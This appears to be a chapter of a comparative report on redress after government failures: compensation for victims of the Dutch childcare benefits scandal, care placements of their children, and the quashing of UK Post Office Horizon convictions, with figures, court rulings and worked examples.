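In December 2020 ministers agreed to pay every recognised victim at least €30,000. This flat-rate payment became known as the Catshuis scheme, after the prime minister's official residence. The government set up an agency, the Uitvoeringsorganisatie Herstel Toeslagen (UHT), to run the recovery. UHT made a quick check of its records, called the first test, and paid if the check showed that the authority had wronged the parent.

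Parents had to apply for compensation by the end of 2023. The number of applications rose from 31,325 in April 2021 to 68,376 at the deadline, and late applications brought it to 69,577. But UHT paid people automatically in a smaller scheme for those who had received other benefits, such as help with rent, because it already knew who was entitled. About 4,800 people whom officials had wrongly refused a payment plan or a debt arrangement received money this way.

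The first test was quick, but it missed 14,805 parents whom UHT recognised as victims after a fuller assessment, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to questions from the lower house of parliament. These parents make up about a third of all recognised victims. Another 5,286 applicants gave up after failing the first test, and some would probably have succeeded if they had continued.

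### The full assessment of each parent

An individual assessment followed the first test. A caseworker went through the records year by year, asked for the parent's account and explained in writing what had happened. If the parent turned out to be a victim, the caseworker apologised on behalf of the state. An independent committee reviewed proposed rejections. In the third quarter of 2025, parents rated their caseworkers 8.2 out of 10 on average and the assessment itself 7.1.

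UHT calculated the amount with a formula. In outline, it returned the benefit that the authority had wrongly withheld or reclaimed and added 25% of that sum for financial loss. For distress, it paid €500 for each half-year between the first bad news and the assessment decision. If the total was under €30,000, the parent kept the flat payment.

Suppose the mother in the example repaid the €10,000 and received her decision eleven years after the first demand. Ignoring interest, she is due €10,000 plus €2,500 plus €11,000 for 22 half-years under the formula. That is €23,500, so she gets the minimum of €30,000. If the authority had taken €40,000 from her, she would get €61,000. With an eleven-year wait, the assessment raises the payment above €30,000 only if the authority took more than €15,200.

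Most parents therefore got the minimum:

| Total after the assessment | Parents |
|---|---|
| Up to €30,000 | 26,532 |
| €30,001 to €60,000 | 11,704 |
| €60,001 to €90,000 | 3,574 |
| More than €90,000 | 1,864 |

The average was about €40,400. UHT had assessed all of the more than 69,000 applications by the end of 2025, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter that Palmen sent to parliament in February. However, the progress report she sent with it lists about 360 cases as still open, mostly because the agency could not reach the parents.

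It is hard to say whether the full assessment was worth five years of work. It added about €455 million to the cost of the flat payments alone, and that money went to the parents from whom the authority had taken the most. It also found the 14,805 victims whom the first test had missed, and it gave parents an explanation, which the flat payments did not. But it delayed the later steps, because parents could not claim for a lost home or job until UHT had finished their assessment.

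Parents used the courts to speed up UHT's decisions. If UHT missed a legal deadline, a court could set a new one and order it to pay a penalty for further delay. According to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, judges had set such deadlines 17,937 times by the end of 2025, and UHT had missed 14,083 of them. It had paid €59 million in penalties for late decisions. The Council of State concluded in June 2026 that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. A district court imposed them again in July, according to *Leermonitor* (2026), the newsletter of Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel, a foundation that handles claims for further losses.

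Many parents also disputed their assessment, and about 7,400 still had an objection open in February 2026. Across all its schemes, UHT had by then settled or closed nearly half of the completed objections without a formal decision. It had upheld 37% of the rest at least in part, most often because of an error in the calculation or a year that nobody had examined. The disputes also delay compensation for parents' other losses, because some parents will not sign a settlement for those until UHT has dealt with their objection. UHT and the finance ministry are now trying to settle both in one agreement.

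### Clearing the debts

A parent with rent arrears and unpaid taxes might have lost the whole €30,000 to creditors. The government therefore cancelled debts that victims had owed to public bodies since before 2021. It also paid off overdue private debts that had arisen between 2006 and June 2021. By the end of 2025 it had cancelled about €1.06 billion in public debts and paid €215.8 million to private creditors, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. It had also returned €5.4 million to parents who had already paid such debts themselves.

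The scheme covers only overdue amounts, so the government pays a parent's missed loan instalments but not the rest of the loan. It also leaves out informal loans, because officials often cannot tell which part of a loan from a relative is overdue. This puts a parent who borrowed from her sister to keep up with the rent at a disadvantage compared with one who fell behind. The ministry says she can use another part of the recovery to claim the loss that led her to borrow.

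The government had also paid 115,368 children up to €10,000 each by the end of 2025, and it pays former partners €10,000. Children receive the money whatever happened to them, including those whom the courts had placed in care. In Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025), Christian Democrat MPs cited a reporting centre for young people, which found that about 40% of the affected young people had dropped out of their studies, against less than 20% nationally. Young people who contact such a centre are probably not typical, so the real gap may be smaller.

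Parents who live outside the Netherlands are less well protected. About 1,700 parents in 45 countries receive support from a separate team, and half of them live in Belgium. Dutch law cannot make a foreign creditor pause collection. The Dutch tax authority does not count the compensation as taxable wealth, but another country may do so, or may stop a parent's benefits because of it. Australia passed a law to protect Robodebt payments from the same problem, but the Dutch government considers it unrealistic to make agreements with so many countries.

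### The queue for actual losses

The formula's 25% was not meant to cover a bankruptcy or the loss of a home. Parents with larger consequential losses could apply to the Commissie Werkelijke Schade (CWS), a committee that examines the evidence, estimates the actual loss and advises UHT on what to pay.

This is fully individual assessment, and it could not keep up with the number of parents. By the end of 2025 the committee had advised on 1,403 cases in total. It can now handle about 900 a year, but about 9,000 parents were waiting, which meant a queue of about ten years. In her July letter to parliament, Palmen estimated ten to twenty years. She had already conceded in February that the committee's method was not designed for so many people.

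A second route to compensation opened through the Stichting (Gelijk)waardig Herstel (SGH), which Princess Laurentien, a member of the Dutch royal family, founded with affected parents. The name means both "equal" and "dignified" recovery. A volunteer listens to the parent over several conversations and helps write an account of what happened. Analysts then turn the account into a list of losses with an amount for each. A parent who accepts the total signs a final settlement with the state.

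SGH had about 7,600 trained volunteers by July 2026, each of whom gives roughly 15 hours to a case. The bottleneck is at the start of the process, where about 3,700 of the 6,181 parents then in its process were still registering or writing their accounts. About 800 were waiting for a calculation. Parents quoted in the foundation's newsletter value being listened to, and one said that coming to SGH felt like coming home. The foundation chose these quotes, so they are weak evidence about parents in general.

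### The Van Dam advice: fixed amounts and presumed causation

At the government's request, a committee under Chris van Dam, a former MP who had chaired the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, advised in January 2025 on making compensation for additional loss simpler and faster. Parents would receive fixed amounts for particular kinds of harm, and the state would presume causation for harm that happened during the period of the repayment demands. Only a small group whose losses did not fit the fixed amounts would need a precise calculation. According to a motion in parliament, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Toeslagen* (2025), the committee wanted SGH to become the main route.

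The finance ministry accepted most of this. In August 2025 its officials stopped approving each SGH list of losses in advance and began checking quality outside individual cases. On 2 December 2025 the ministry opened an online portal, MijnHerstel ("my recovery"), for parents who would rather list their losses themselves than tell their story. SGH and MijnHerstel use the same list of fixed amounts.

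| Route | How it establishes the loss | Who must show what caused it |
|---|---|---|
| CWS | The committee examines evidence and advises UHT | The parent |
| SGH | A volunteer helps write the parent's account; analysts apply fixed amounts | Nobody; causation is presumed |
| MijnHerstel | The parent lists the losses online; officials apply fixed amounts | Nobody; causation is presumed |
| Individual calculation, from summer 2026 | Officials calculate the loss from evidence | The parent |

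An individual calculation is more exact than the fixed amounts but often produces less money, because the fixed amounts presume that the demand caused the losses. Suppose the mother in the example lost her job and had to sell her home in the two years after the demand. The fixed amounts might be €30,000 for the job and €50,000 for the home, or €80,000 in all. Her actual losses were €40,000 and €90,000, or €130,000 in all. But she also separated from her partner in those years, and her employer was cutting staff. If she has an even chance of showing that the demand caused each loss, an individual calculation is worth €65,000 to her on average. It is worth more than the fixed offer only if her chance is above about 62% for each loss.

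According to the Ministerie van Financiën, a parent who has entered the individual calculation can no longer fall back on the fixed amount. The rule discourages parents from trying the exact method just in case it pays more, which would create another queue. But it also means that parents with the worst losses must risk getting less than the fixed amount to recover them. The ministry offers them an information meeting before they choose.

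Awards so far fit this reasoning but do not prove it. In December 2025 MPs from the VVD, a liberal party, pointed out that SGH was paying an average of €72,937 and CWS €26,000, and asked how the government could treat parents equally given that gap. The presumption must explain part of the gap, but parents chose their own route, so the two groups may have had different losses. A small scheme in which parents' lawyers negotiated directly with the state paid 182 parents an average of €100,070, with a median of €74,480. Evidently, people with large, well-documented losses can do well without fixed amounts.

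The presumption is also hard to defend for parents who had to repay very little. A demand for €400 is a much less plausible cause of divorce than one for €40,000. The ministry has therefore not let parents with small repayments straight into the two fixed-amount routes. SGH worked out special conditions for them with the ministry, and in early 2026 the government was still deciding what to do with the group as a whole. Parents who had suffered only from the fraud label were also excluded, because their debts had been correct, and there was no route for former partners who had lost more than €10,000.

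### NRC's finding that 20,000 parents were not victims

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. NRC's sources were internal emails and memos and seven people closely involved in the assessments, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Senior officials and politicians had reportedly ignored warnings, and the extra cases had delayed help for real victims. If the figure is right, nearly half of all recognised parents were wrongly recognised, and they received at least €600 million in compensation.

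Part of the dispute concerns unanswered letters. UHT could recognise a parent if the tax authority had stopped her benefit without examining her case. If she said nobody had asked her for documents, and UHT could not show that the authority had written to her, this counted in her favour. But the authority had a database of the letters it had sent and received, which government auditors reported on in February 2026 and the ministry accepted as reliable. Some parents may therefore have received a request for documents and not answered it.

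Palmen replied on 3 July in a second letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). She called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. The database shows that the authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent responded. A parent's silence could be one reason for concluding that the authority had stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case, but it was never a separate ground for recognition. Officials also considered whether the authority had demanded too many documents, pursued the parent with zero tolerance, failed to ask for missing information, or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity. Several of these could apply to the same parent.

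She refused to reopen the assessments because that would mean interviewing every parent again, and because the state had promised recognised victims that they would keep their money. The government uses the database in objections and court cases, and is considering using it to limit further payments under later schemes. Parents whom the government recognised as victims by mistake can still claim for additional loss.

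Palmen's reply shows that nobody knows the number, but not that it is small. NRC's figure is an estimate by insiders. A random sample of 400 files would be enough to estimate the share to within about five percentage points, without threatening anyone's award. Palmen would presumably object that files cannot settle a case without the parent's account, but the sample could include interviews with volunteers. The government could then judge whether its criteria had been too loose.

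Even if NRC is right, strict rules might not have been better. UHT set its criteria after the first test had turned away thousands of real victims. The scandal itself began when officials treated missing paperwork as proof of guilt, and asking parents to prove that they had never received a letter would have repeated that mistake. But because of the flat payment, each wrong recognition cost at least €30,000, and the presumption of causation can add tens of thousands more.

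### The cost and the end-2027 target

The repair had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. Basic compensation under the Catshuis scheme and the full assessments made up €1.7 billion of this. The rest includes cancelled debts, payments to children, help from local councils, compensation for additional loss, and a recovery agency with about 1,900 full-time staff. The total budget is €11.3 billion, and the government expects to need no more than €11.6 billion. That is about €265,000 per recognised parent, more than six times the average payment after a full assessment.

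SGH also costs more than planned. Dirk Kiers, a board member, partly blamed the ministry's demand for documents proving losses, which the Van Dam advice was supposed to reduce.

More than 20,000 parents had claimed for additional loss by June 2026, and the ministry expected about 26,000 to do so eventually. By the end of 2025 it had paid 3,348 parents. MijnHerstel had started slowly, with about 2,300 parents registered and 75 settlements signed by early July. Parents in the CWS queue who did not choose between SGH and MijnHerstel by 1 September were due to move to MijnHerstel automatically, though they could still switch.

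Four in five parents who have made a choice picked SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), although an offer through MijnHerstel can arrive within a month and SGH takes about three times as long. One likely reason is distrust, because MijnHerstel belongs to the ministry, and Christian Democrat MPs have said in another context that parents see the ministry as the culprit. Parents may also want someone to hear what happened to them, which an online form does not offer.

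That preference is now the main threat to the timetable. When Palmen sent parliament her half-year report in September 2026, SGH was completing about 300 cases a month and needed to complete at least 675. Over the 15 months from October 2026 to December 2027, the higher rate would clear about 10,000 cases and the current one 4,500. Even 300 may be too high. SGH's own count of settlements rose from 1,769 at the end of 2025 to 2,880 at the end of July 2026, or about 160 a month, so either it has sped up sharply or the two counts measure different things.

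Palmen has appointed a taskforce to find ways to speed up the work, and warned that these may require more from parents and lawyers. About 1,000 parents had registered with SGH but done nothing further, and some lawyers have so many clients that their cases pile up. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a set of written questions from an MP, cited a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days for SGH to start on their claims.

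In October the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines for the support that local councils give to parents (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). It would also give parents abroad the same deadlines as those in the Netherlands. Meanwhile, the target for financial compensation has become easier to meet. In July the government still aimed to have compensated every parent by the end of 2027, but by September, according to Dagblad010, it aimed to have made an offer by that date to everyone entitled to additional compensation.

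## The Dutch children placed in care

Since 2005, Dutch judges have authorised care placements for more than 3,500 children whose parents the state has recognised as victims of the benefits scandal. Child protection workers, not the tax authority, requested the placements, and judges approved them, often without knowing that an official error had caused the family's debts. The government later cancelled many of those debts and paid the parents, but this did not reverse any placement. By then, many of the children had spent years with another family.

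### From a repayment demand to foster care

*Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025), the report of a state commission led by Mariëtte Hamer, gives the fullest account of how this happened. It includes a composite story based on many families. The tax authority demands €22,000 and stops the childcare benefit. The parents can no longer pay for the nursery, so one gives up work to look after the children and the other takes on extra hours. They argue about money, one of them leaves, and they have to give up the house. The remaining parent asks the local council for help. A care worker visits while the children are fighting, notices a broken sofa and bare windows, and recommends placing the children in care.

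A judge must authorise a forced placement. The request comes either from the Child Protection Council, a government service that investigates families, or from one of the agencies that carry out protection orders. The agencies made about 70% of the requests in the scandal cases. Some placements never reached a judge, because parents agreed after a worker warned that refusing would lead to a court order.

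Poverty could look like neglect. One mother, whose file gave neglect as the reason for the placement, told the commission that she couldn't afford a washing machine but had never sent her son to school dirty. The fraud label also made parents seem unreliable, and judges tended to treat the agencies' reports as objective. By the time a judge saw the case, many families did have serious problems, so a placement could be reasonable on the evidence and still result from a wrongful demand for repayment.

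### Why clearing the debts did not bring the children home

*Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026), a report by the Dutch television programme EenVandaag, tells the story of Gerda and Jürgen Deceuninck. The scandal left them in serious financial trouble, and their daughters, Zoë and Nora, went to a foster family, Nora when she was three months old. The placement was meant to be temporary, while the parents sorted out their affairs. They recovered their parental authority only after the scandal became public and after a long series of legal proceedings. The girls still did not go home at once, because their life was with the foster family. Zoë returned in 2025 after 10 years and 9 months, and Nora in the summer of 2026 after 11 years and 9 months. The family has since left the Netherlands.

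The effects of separation also tended to prolong it. The commission heard of parents who could not afford the fare to visit their children or get time off for a meeting, and of guardians who took this for a lack of interest. The agency might reduce visits if foster parents found a child restless afterwards, or if the parents protested. Some parents who cooperated politely later learned that their children had thought their parents agreed with the placement and no longer wanted them.

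An official deciding whether a child should return home has to consider what is best for the child now, and after ten years that may be to stay in care. The official can order a return only until the child turns 18, and by September 2023, 47% of the children on the justice ministry's list were already adults.

### How many children

The justice ministry and Statistics Netherlands (CBS) have published steadily rising totals.

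| Source and date | Children | Placements counted | Still away from home |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS, October 2021 | 1,115 | 2015 to 2020 | Not given |
| CBS, May 2022 | 1,675 | 2015 to 2021 | 555 at the end of 2021 |
| CBS, April 2023 | 2,090 | 2015 to June 2022 | Almost 650 in June 2022 |
| Justice ministry, November 2023 | 3,103 | Authorised by a judge since 2005 | Unknown |
| Justice ministry, December 2024 | 3,532 | Authorised by a judge since 2005 | Unknown |

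GGZ Totaal, a mental health news site, attributes the 2022 increase to an extra year of data and to more parents registering as victims, so the rise does not mean that judges were ordering more placements. The ministry's total is higher mainly because it covers ten more years. Officials produced it by matching the tax authority's list of victims' children with records from the courts and the Child Protection Council. According to Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Bijlagen Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the courts had centrally recorded placement requests but not their outcomes, so staff had to open files to see which requests judges had granted.

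Both totals are too low because they leave out voluntary placements. But the ministry's total may also include children who should not be counted. Its list has no dates, so some children may have entered care before the tax authority wronged their parents. The list also depends on which parents the state recognised as victims. If NRC is right that the government recognised 20,000 parents by mistake, some children on the list do not belong there.

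In September 2026 EenVandaag put the total number of children placed in care at over 3,500 and estimated that only 5% of them, or about 175, had returned. It gave no source for the estimate, and the CBS figures look very different. Dagblad010's *Kinderen toeslagenouders willen onderzoek naar uithuisplaatsing* (2026) cites the CBS finding that almost 650 children were still not living at home in June 2022. That leaves about 1,440 of the 2,090 in the CBS count who were no longer in care. Many of them may have turned 18 in care and never gone back to their parents, since 68% of the children in the count were 12 or older when they entered care. The 5% could be right if it covers only children who returned to their parents, but the CBS figures are safer to rely on. In December, EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026) reported recent estimates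 of nearly 5,000 children.

### The dispute over cause

The justice inspectorate asked CBS whether the scandal had made child protection measures more likely. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (CBS, 2022) studied about 4,100 families whom the tax authority had wronged between 2012 and 2018. It compared them with 1.2 million other families that had received childcare benefit, and then with a smaller group that had been in similar circumstances before the wrongful demands. It measured whether a judge imposed a supervision order or transferred parental authority to a guardian within three years.

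Affected families received child protection measures about four times as often as the broad comparison group, but this was already true before the repayment demands. Their rate did not rise significantly afterwards and was no higher than that of similar families. Many had been vulnerable from the start: 48% were single-parent families and 73% had more debts than assets.

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's 2022 letter to the minister, *Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming*, concluded that the analyses showed the scandal had not increased the chance of a child protection measure. This is a stronger claim than the CBS finding that there was no evidence of an increase. CBS had made the same mistake in a heading of its own summary. In January 2023 it reworded three headings but kept its conclusions, according to the inspectorate's *Addendum bij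 brief Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming*. The inspectorate acknowledged that a comparison of groups could not rule out an effect in individual cases.

The study has several other limits. It counted all protection measures together, so its result would not show whether debt had turned an existing supervision order into a placement. CBS did not know whether a family had to repay €1,500 or €50,000. It could include only parents with a completed full assessment, about 7,500 of the 25,000 recognised at the time, who were harmed in the relevant years. CBS used the best available approximation of when the harm began. If that date was too late for some families, the study would have counted measures that followed the harm as coming before it.

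An invented example shows how large an effect the study could miss. Suppose 4% of similar unaffected families, or 164 out of 4,100, receive a measure within three years. With two groups of this size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of about 35 families. The demands could therefore have led to measures in 30 extra families without CBS detecting it. At the same rate, that would be about 320 families among all 43,753 recognised parents. But if the scandal had caused half of all the measures in affected families, CBS would have found 328 instead of 164, a difference it could hardly have missed.

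Several parties in parliament also objected to the inspectorates doing the investigating, arguing that they were part of the system that had overlooked the problem. This led to the Hamer commission. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid went on to publish a second study, *Het kind van de rekening*, which describes the effects of poverty and insecurity on parents and children.

The commission drew on interviews with about 100 parents and children and on 74 case files. About a quarter of the families had no significant problems before the demand. More than a quarter had problems they could manage, and about another quarter already had severe ones, such as addiction or violence. The rest did not fit these groups, and in a few cases the placement came before the demand. The commission concluded that a considerable share of the placements would not have happened if the demands had not been made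 or if the families had received earlier help to stabilise their finances.

Unlike the CBS averages, this evidence shows how a demand could lead to a placement. It does not show how often this happened, because the families had volunteered and there was no comparison group. The commission asked CBS for more data, but CBS refused, saying it had no reliable start dates for the harm and no records of court-ordered placements in unaffected families for comparison.

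The two findings are partly compatible. Hundreds of families probably lost their children because of debt, but the claim that the scandal played a large role in most of the placements is hard to reconcile with the CBS result. The group figures also cannot show why a judge placed a particular child in care, so a child who wants to know needs someone to read her file.

### Money, support and an apology

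The payments of up to €10,000 to victims' children vary only with age, so a child who spent ten years in foster care gets the same as one of the same age who stayed at home. The commission found that some young people spent the money immediately on debts they had run up while in care. One who received €8,000 said it came with little explanation and no help in managing it. Local councils also offer help with housing, work, money, family and care, but its quality varies by council.

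The commission wanted the government to recognise children placed in care as victims in their own right and give them financial support, legal aid and long-term guidance through a national scheme. It advised against building a new bureaucracy, because many of the children no longer trust official bodies.

A government-funded support team helps families after a child is placed in care. Its specialists work with the parents, the children and the protection workers to write an explanation of the family's problems. However, agencies and judges regularly regard a report the parents agree with as biased in the parents' favour. In late 2023 the justice ministry sent 1,876 letters offering parents support. Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026) reports that the support service, apparently this team, will accept new families only until 31 December 2026 and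 close in April 2028. The government plans to apologise to the children in January 2027, more than a year after first announcing the apology.

### The argument over reopening the files

Many families had hoped that the commission would re-examine their cases, but it reported only on the general pattern. In September 2026 a group of children and relatives gave MPs a letter, backed by more than 300 children, asking for an independent review of individual files. A review could help some of the younger children go home. For the others it might correct the record, which some fear officials will use against them when they have children themselves. It could also give an answer to the Deceuninck girls, who asked their parents whether the placement had been their fault.

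Researchers at the University of Groningen have been ready to carry out such reviews since 2022. Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, is considering a trial in 2027 with a few files, giving priority to open cases. She told EenVandaag that the government must put the work out to tender and first has to settle the legal framework and protect privacy. Elianne Zijlstra, a professor at Groningen, objects that choosing some children and not others would further damage their trust in the state.

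Her objection would be strong if the government never went beyond the trial. Handling open cases first makes sense, because only children who are still minors can lose the chance to return while they wait. The case for four years of preparation is much weaker, since a child who was 14 when the Groningen researchers were ready is now an adult.

### The Hague judgment of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague ruled in an interim judgment that the state was liable to the children of one affected mother. *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) reports that the tax authority had reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 from her over eight years, and that she lost her home twice. She later got nearly €200,000 back, but all of it went to pay her debts. Two of her children had received €8,000 each and the third €6,000. Press reports of the judgment do not mention a care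 placement, but the ruling matters for children in care because it gives some victims' children a claim of their own.

The state argued that it had accepted liability only towards the mother. The court agreed that this did not automatically extend to the children, because the rules the state had broken existed to protect the parent who applied for the benefit. It instead based the state's liability to the children on an unwritten duty of care. Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* explains that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child requires governments to consider the interests of children affected by their decisions. The state could foresee that demands on this scale would push the family into severe hardship, and it had not sufficiently considered the children.

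The court stressed that the case was exceptional and did not make the state liable to every victim's child. It did not say how large the demands must be, or how long they must last, for other children's claims to succeed. On 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put written questions about the ruling to the finance ministry in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

The court has not decided what harm the children suffered or what the state must pay. It saw signs that other problems in the family had also affected them, so it will have to separate those from the effects of the debt. Parents who claim for further losses can use routes that presume causation, but the ruling does not extend that presumption to the children. The court has called a hearing to plan the next steps and urged both sides to settle.

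## The Post Office Horizon convictions and how they were quashed

British post offices have used the Horizon accounting system since late 1999. The Post Office relied on Horizon's figures to prosecute hundreds of branch operators and staff for theft, fraud and false accounting. The courts have cleared about 100 of them in individual appeals. Two laws passed in 2024 cleared nearly 700 more without a review of their cases.

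In Australia and the Netherlands, the governments could cancel most of the wrong decisions themselves, because their own officials had made them. But the Horizon cases ended in criminal convictions, which no minister or official can cancel.

### How a false shortfall became a debt

Horizon uses the transactions that staff enter to calculate how much cash and stock a branch should hold. At the end of each trading period, the branch manager, officially called a subpostmaster, compares this figure with what is in the safe. Suppose a branch has £10,000 and receives a delivery of £2,000. The manager correctly counts £12,000. But if a bug makes Horizon record the delivery twice, its figure is £14,000, and the branch appears to be £2,000 short.

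Branch managers' standard contract with the Post Office made them responsible for accounting shortfalls, according to the House of Lords Library (2024). A manager could pay or dispute the figure, but the Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was reliable. The High Court ruled largely in the managers' favour on the meaning of the contract in 2019, long after many had paid.

Managers also had to sign off the accounts to carry on trading. Some who could not pay declared cash that was not there, so they could be charged with false accounting over a loss that may never have happened. This is one reason some pleaded guilty.

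### How computer records became proof

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and the courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not. The change took effect while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

The presumption that computers work correctly means courts do not have to hear expert evidence about every phone bill. If a defendant produces some evidence of a fault, the prosecution has to prove that the record is reliable. But the Post Office and Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, held the error reports a branch manager needed. The Post Office also investigated and prosecuted many of these cases itself in England and Wales.

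The Post Office had a legal duty to investigate reasonable lines of enquiry and disclose anything that might undermine its case. The Court of Appeal found in *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021) that it did neither adequately. The Post Office treated a shortfall on Horizon as proof of a loss and left the accused to prove that no loss had occurred. Each conviction then seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable.

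Even a system that is nearly always right can be poor evidence of theft. In an invented example, 10,000 branches each produce 12 accounts a year, and Horizon gets 99.9% of them right. If every error shows up as a shortfall, that makes 120 false shortfalls a year. If managers steal from the branch in another 60 accounts, two-thirds of all shortfalls involve innocent managers. A court that knew only the 99.9% figure might have assumed that most shortfalls were thefts.

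### The Dalmellington bug, step by step

A group of 555 managers sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled on whether Horizon worked. One of the best-documented faults is the Dalmellington bug, named after a Scottish branch. *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) explains how it happened when a manager transferred cash to an "outreach" branch, such as a mobile van or a counter in a village hall.

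1. Horizon forced a user to log out while a script, or small program, that ran at log-on was still unfinished. It should have closed the script but left it on a list of incomplete tasks.
2. The user logged back in and recorded a transfer of cash, which travels in a pouch with its own barcode.
3. Horizon checked the list, found the old script and wrongly concluded that the transfer was incomplete. It left the pouch screen open with the Enter key still active.
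4. Each time the user pressed Enter, Horizon recorded the same transfer again.

In October 2015 the Dalmellington manager tried to transfer £8,000 and pressed Enter three more times, so Horizon recorded £32,000. The extra £24,000 did not exist, so a cash count would have come up £24,000 short of the accounts.

Fujitsu then searched its records for duplicate pouch numbers and found 112 possible cases since 2010. In 108 of them, the Post Office had corrected the accounts or the manager had reversed the duplicate entry. The Post Office argued that this showed its checks had worked. Fraser agreed that, on the evidence, the managers known to be affected did not have to pay for the false shortfalls. But for five years people had corrected the amounts without anyone realising that the software was at fault. The Post Office's barrister suggested that an outsider could not tell the bug from a person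 entering the same delivery twice. Fraser thought this helped the managers' case, because it meant a software error could look like a human one.

Another bug reused the previous year's data in some branches' accounts. One branch had a false loss of £9,799.88. The two branches with the largest discrepancies reported them, and the Post Office wrote off the amounts but did not ask Fujitsu to investigate. The error recurred a year later, and this time a report from one of the branches reached Fujitsu, which found the cause within days. As with the Robodebt appeals, correcting individual cases had left the fault in place.

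Fujitsu staff knew about some faults much earlier. One staff member wrote in 2006 that a problem with transferring cash inside a branch "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser (2019), in *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*, went through 29 alleged faults, some of which could not affect branch accounts. But the experts on both sides agreed there was strong evidence that at least 12 had caused lasting discrepancies.

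Fraser's findings showed a real risk of false shortfalls throughout the years of the prosecutions. He did not have to decide which managers' shortfalls were false. The risk was enough to make a conviction unsafe if it depended on Horizon, even though it did not prove the person innocent.

### Appeals, one person at a time

Overturning a conviction is ordinarily slow, and the convicted person has to start the process. Under the rules described in the explanatory notes to the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*, someone convicted in the Crown Court has 28 days to ask for permission to appeal. Someone who pleaded guilty in a magistrates' court has no right of appeal against the conviction. In either case, the Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC), which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, can refer the case to a higher court if there is a real possibility that the conviction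 will not be upheld.

After Fraser's judgment, the CCRC referred the cases that became *Hamilton*. The Court of Appeal heard 42 of them together and in April 2021 quashed the convictions of 39 people, three of whom had already died. The Post Office conceded that most of the appellants had not had a fair trial but denied, in all but four cases, that prosecuting them had been wrong in itself. The court disagreed, finding the failures to investigate and disclose so serious that the prosecutions were "an affront to the conscience of the court".

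The other three appeals failed because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the prosecution's case. Each outcome therefore depended on the evidence against that person, and the judges examined all 42 cases individually.

The CCRC's *39 convictions quashed in post office cases* reports that six other people had already won at Southwark Crown Court, bringing the total to 45 by April 2021. *More convictions quashed*, a campaigning journalist's account on Post Office Scandal, records the 97th successful appeal in January 2024. At that rate of 52 people in 33 months, the courts would have needed about 36 years to clear the people whom the two Acts cleared in 2024.

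The comparison is a little unfair to the courts, which had shown they could hear dozens of cases together. Much of the delay came from finding victims, persuading them to appeal and obtaining their files. Some victims did not want to go to court again.

### The 2024 Acts, whole classes at once

The UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* (2024) quashed every qualifying conviction in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May 2024, the day it became law. Nobody had to apply. A conviction qualified if it met five conditions:

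- The alleged offence took place, at least partly, between 23 September 1996 and 31 December 2018.
- The offence was theft, fraud, false accounting, handling stolen goods, money laundering or a related offence such as conspiracy.
- The accused was running or working for a post office business.
- The alleged offence was connected with that work.
- The business was using Horizon at the time.

In England and Wales, the prosecutor also had to be the Post Office (defined to include Royal Mail companies) or the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor. The Act excluded any conviction that the Court of Appeal had already considered. The conditions did not require that Horizon had contributed to the shortfall or that the prosecution had used Horizon figures.

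Scotland has its own legal system and needed its own law. The Scottish Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024* followed on 13 June. Unlike the UK Act, it did not exclude people who had already lost an appeal.

| | Individual appeals | UK Act | Scottish Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act first | The convicted person or the CCRC | Nobody | Nobody |
| Question asked | Is this conviction unsafe? | Does it meet the fixed conditions? | Does it meet the fixed conditions? |
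| People who had already lost an appeal | Can try again, usually through the CCRC | Excluded | Included |
| People cleared | 101 in the Ministry of Justice's count | 611 in England and Wales (October 2025); 12 in Northern Ireland (September 2024) | 64 (February 2026) |

These totals count people rather than convictions. Prosecutors often charged one person with several offences, so the 605 people identified in England and Wales by May 2025 had 2,157 convictions between them, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025).

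### Finding the people whom the law had cleared

The Act quashed the convictions without naming the people convicted. The legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg had objected to the original plan because nobody would know whom it had cleared. According to the Institute for Government, a think tank, ministers appear to have responded to this objection by requiring officials to find the convictions, tell the people concerned and have the court replace its record.

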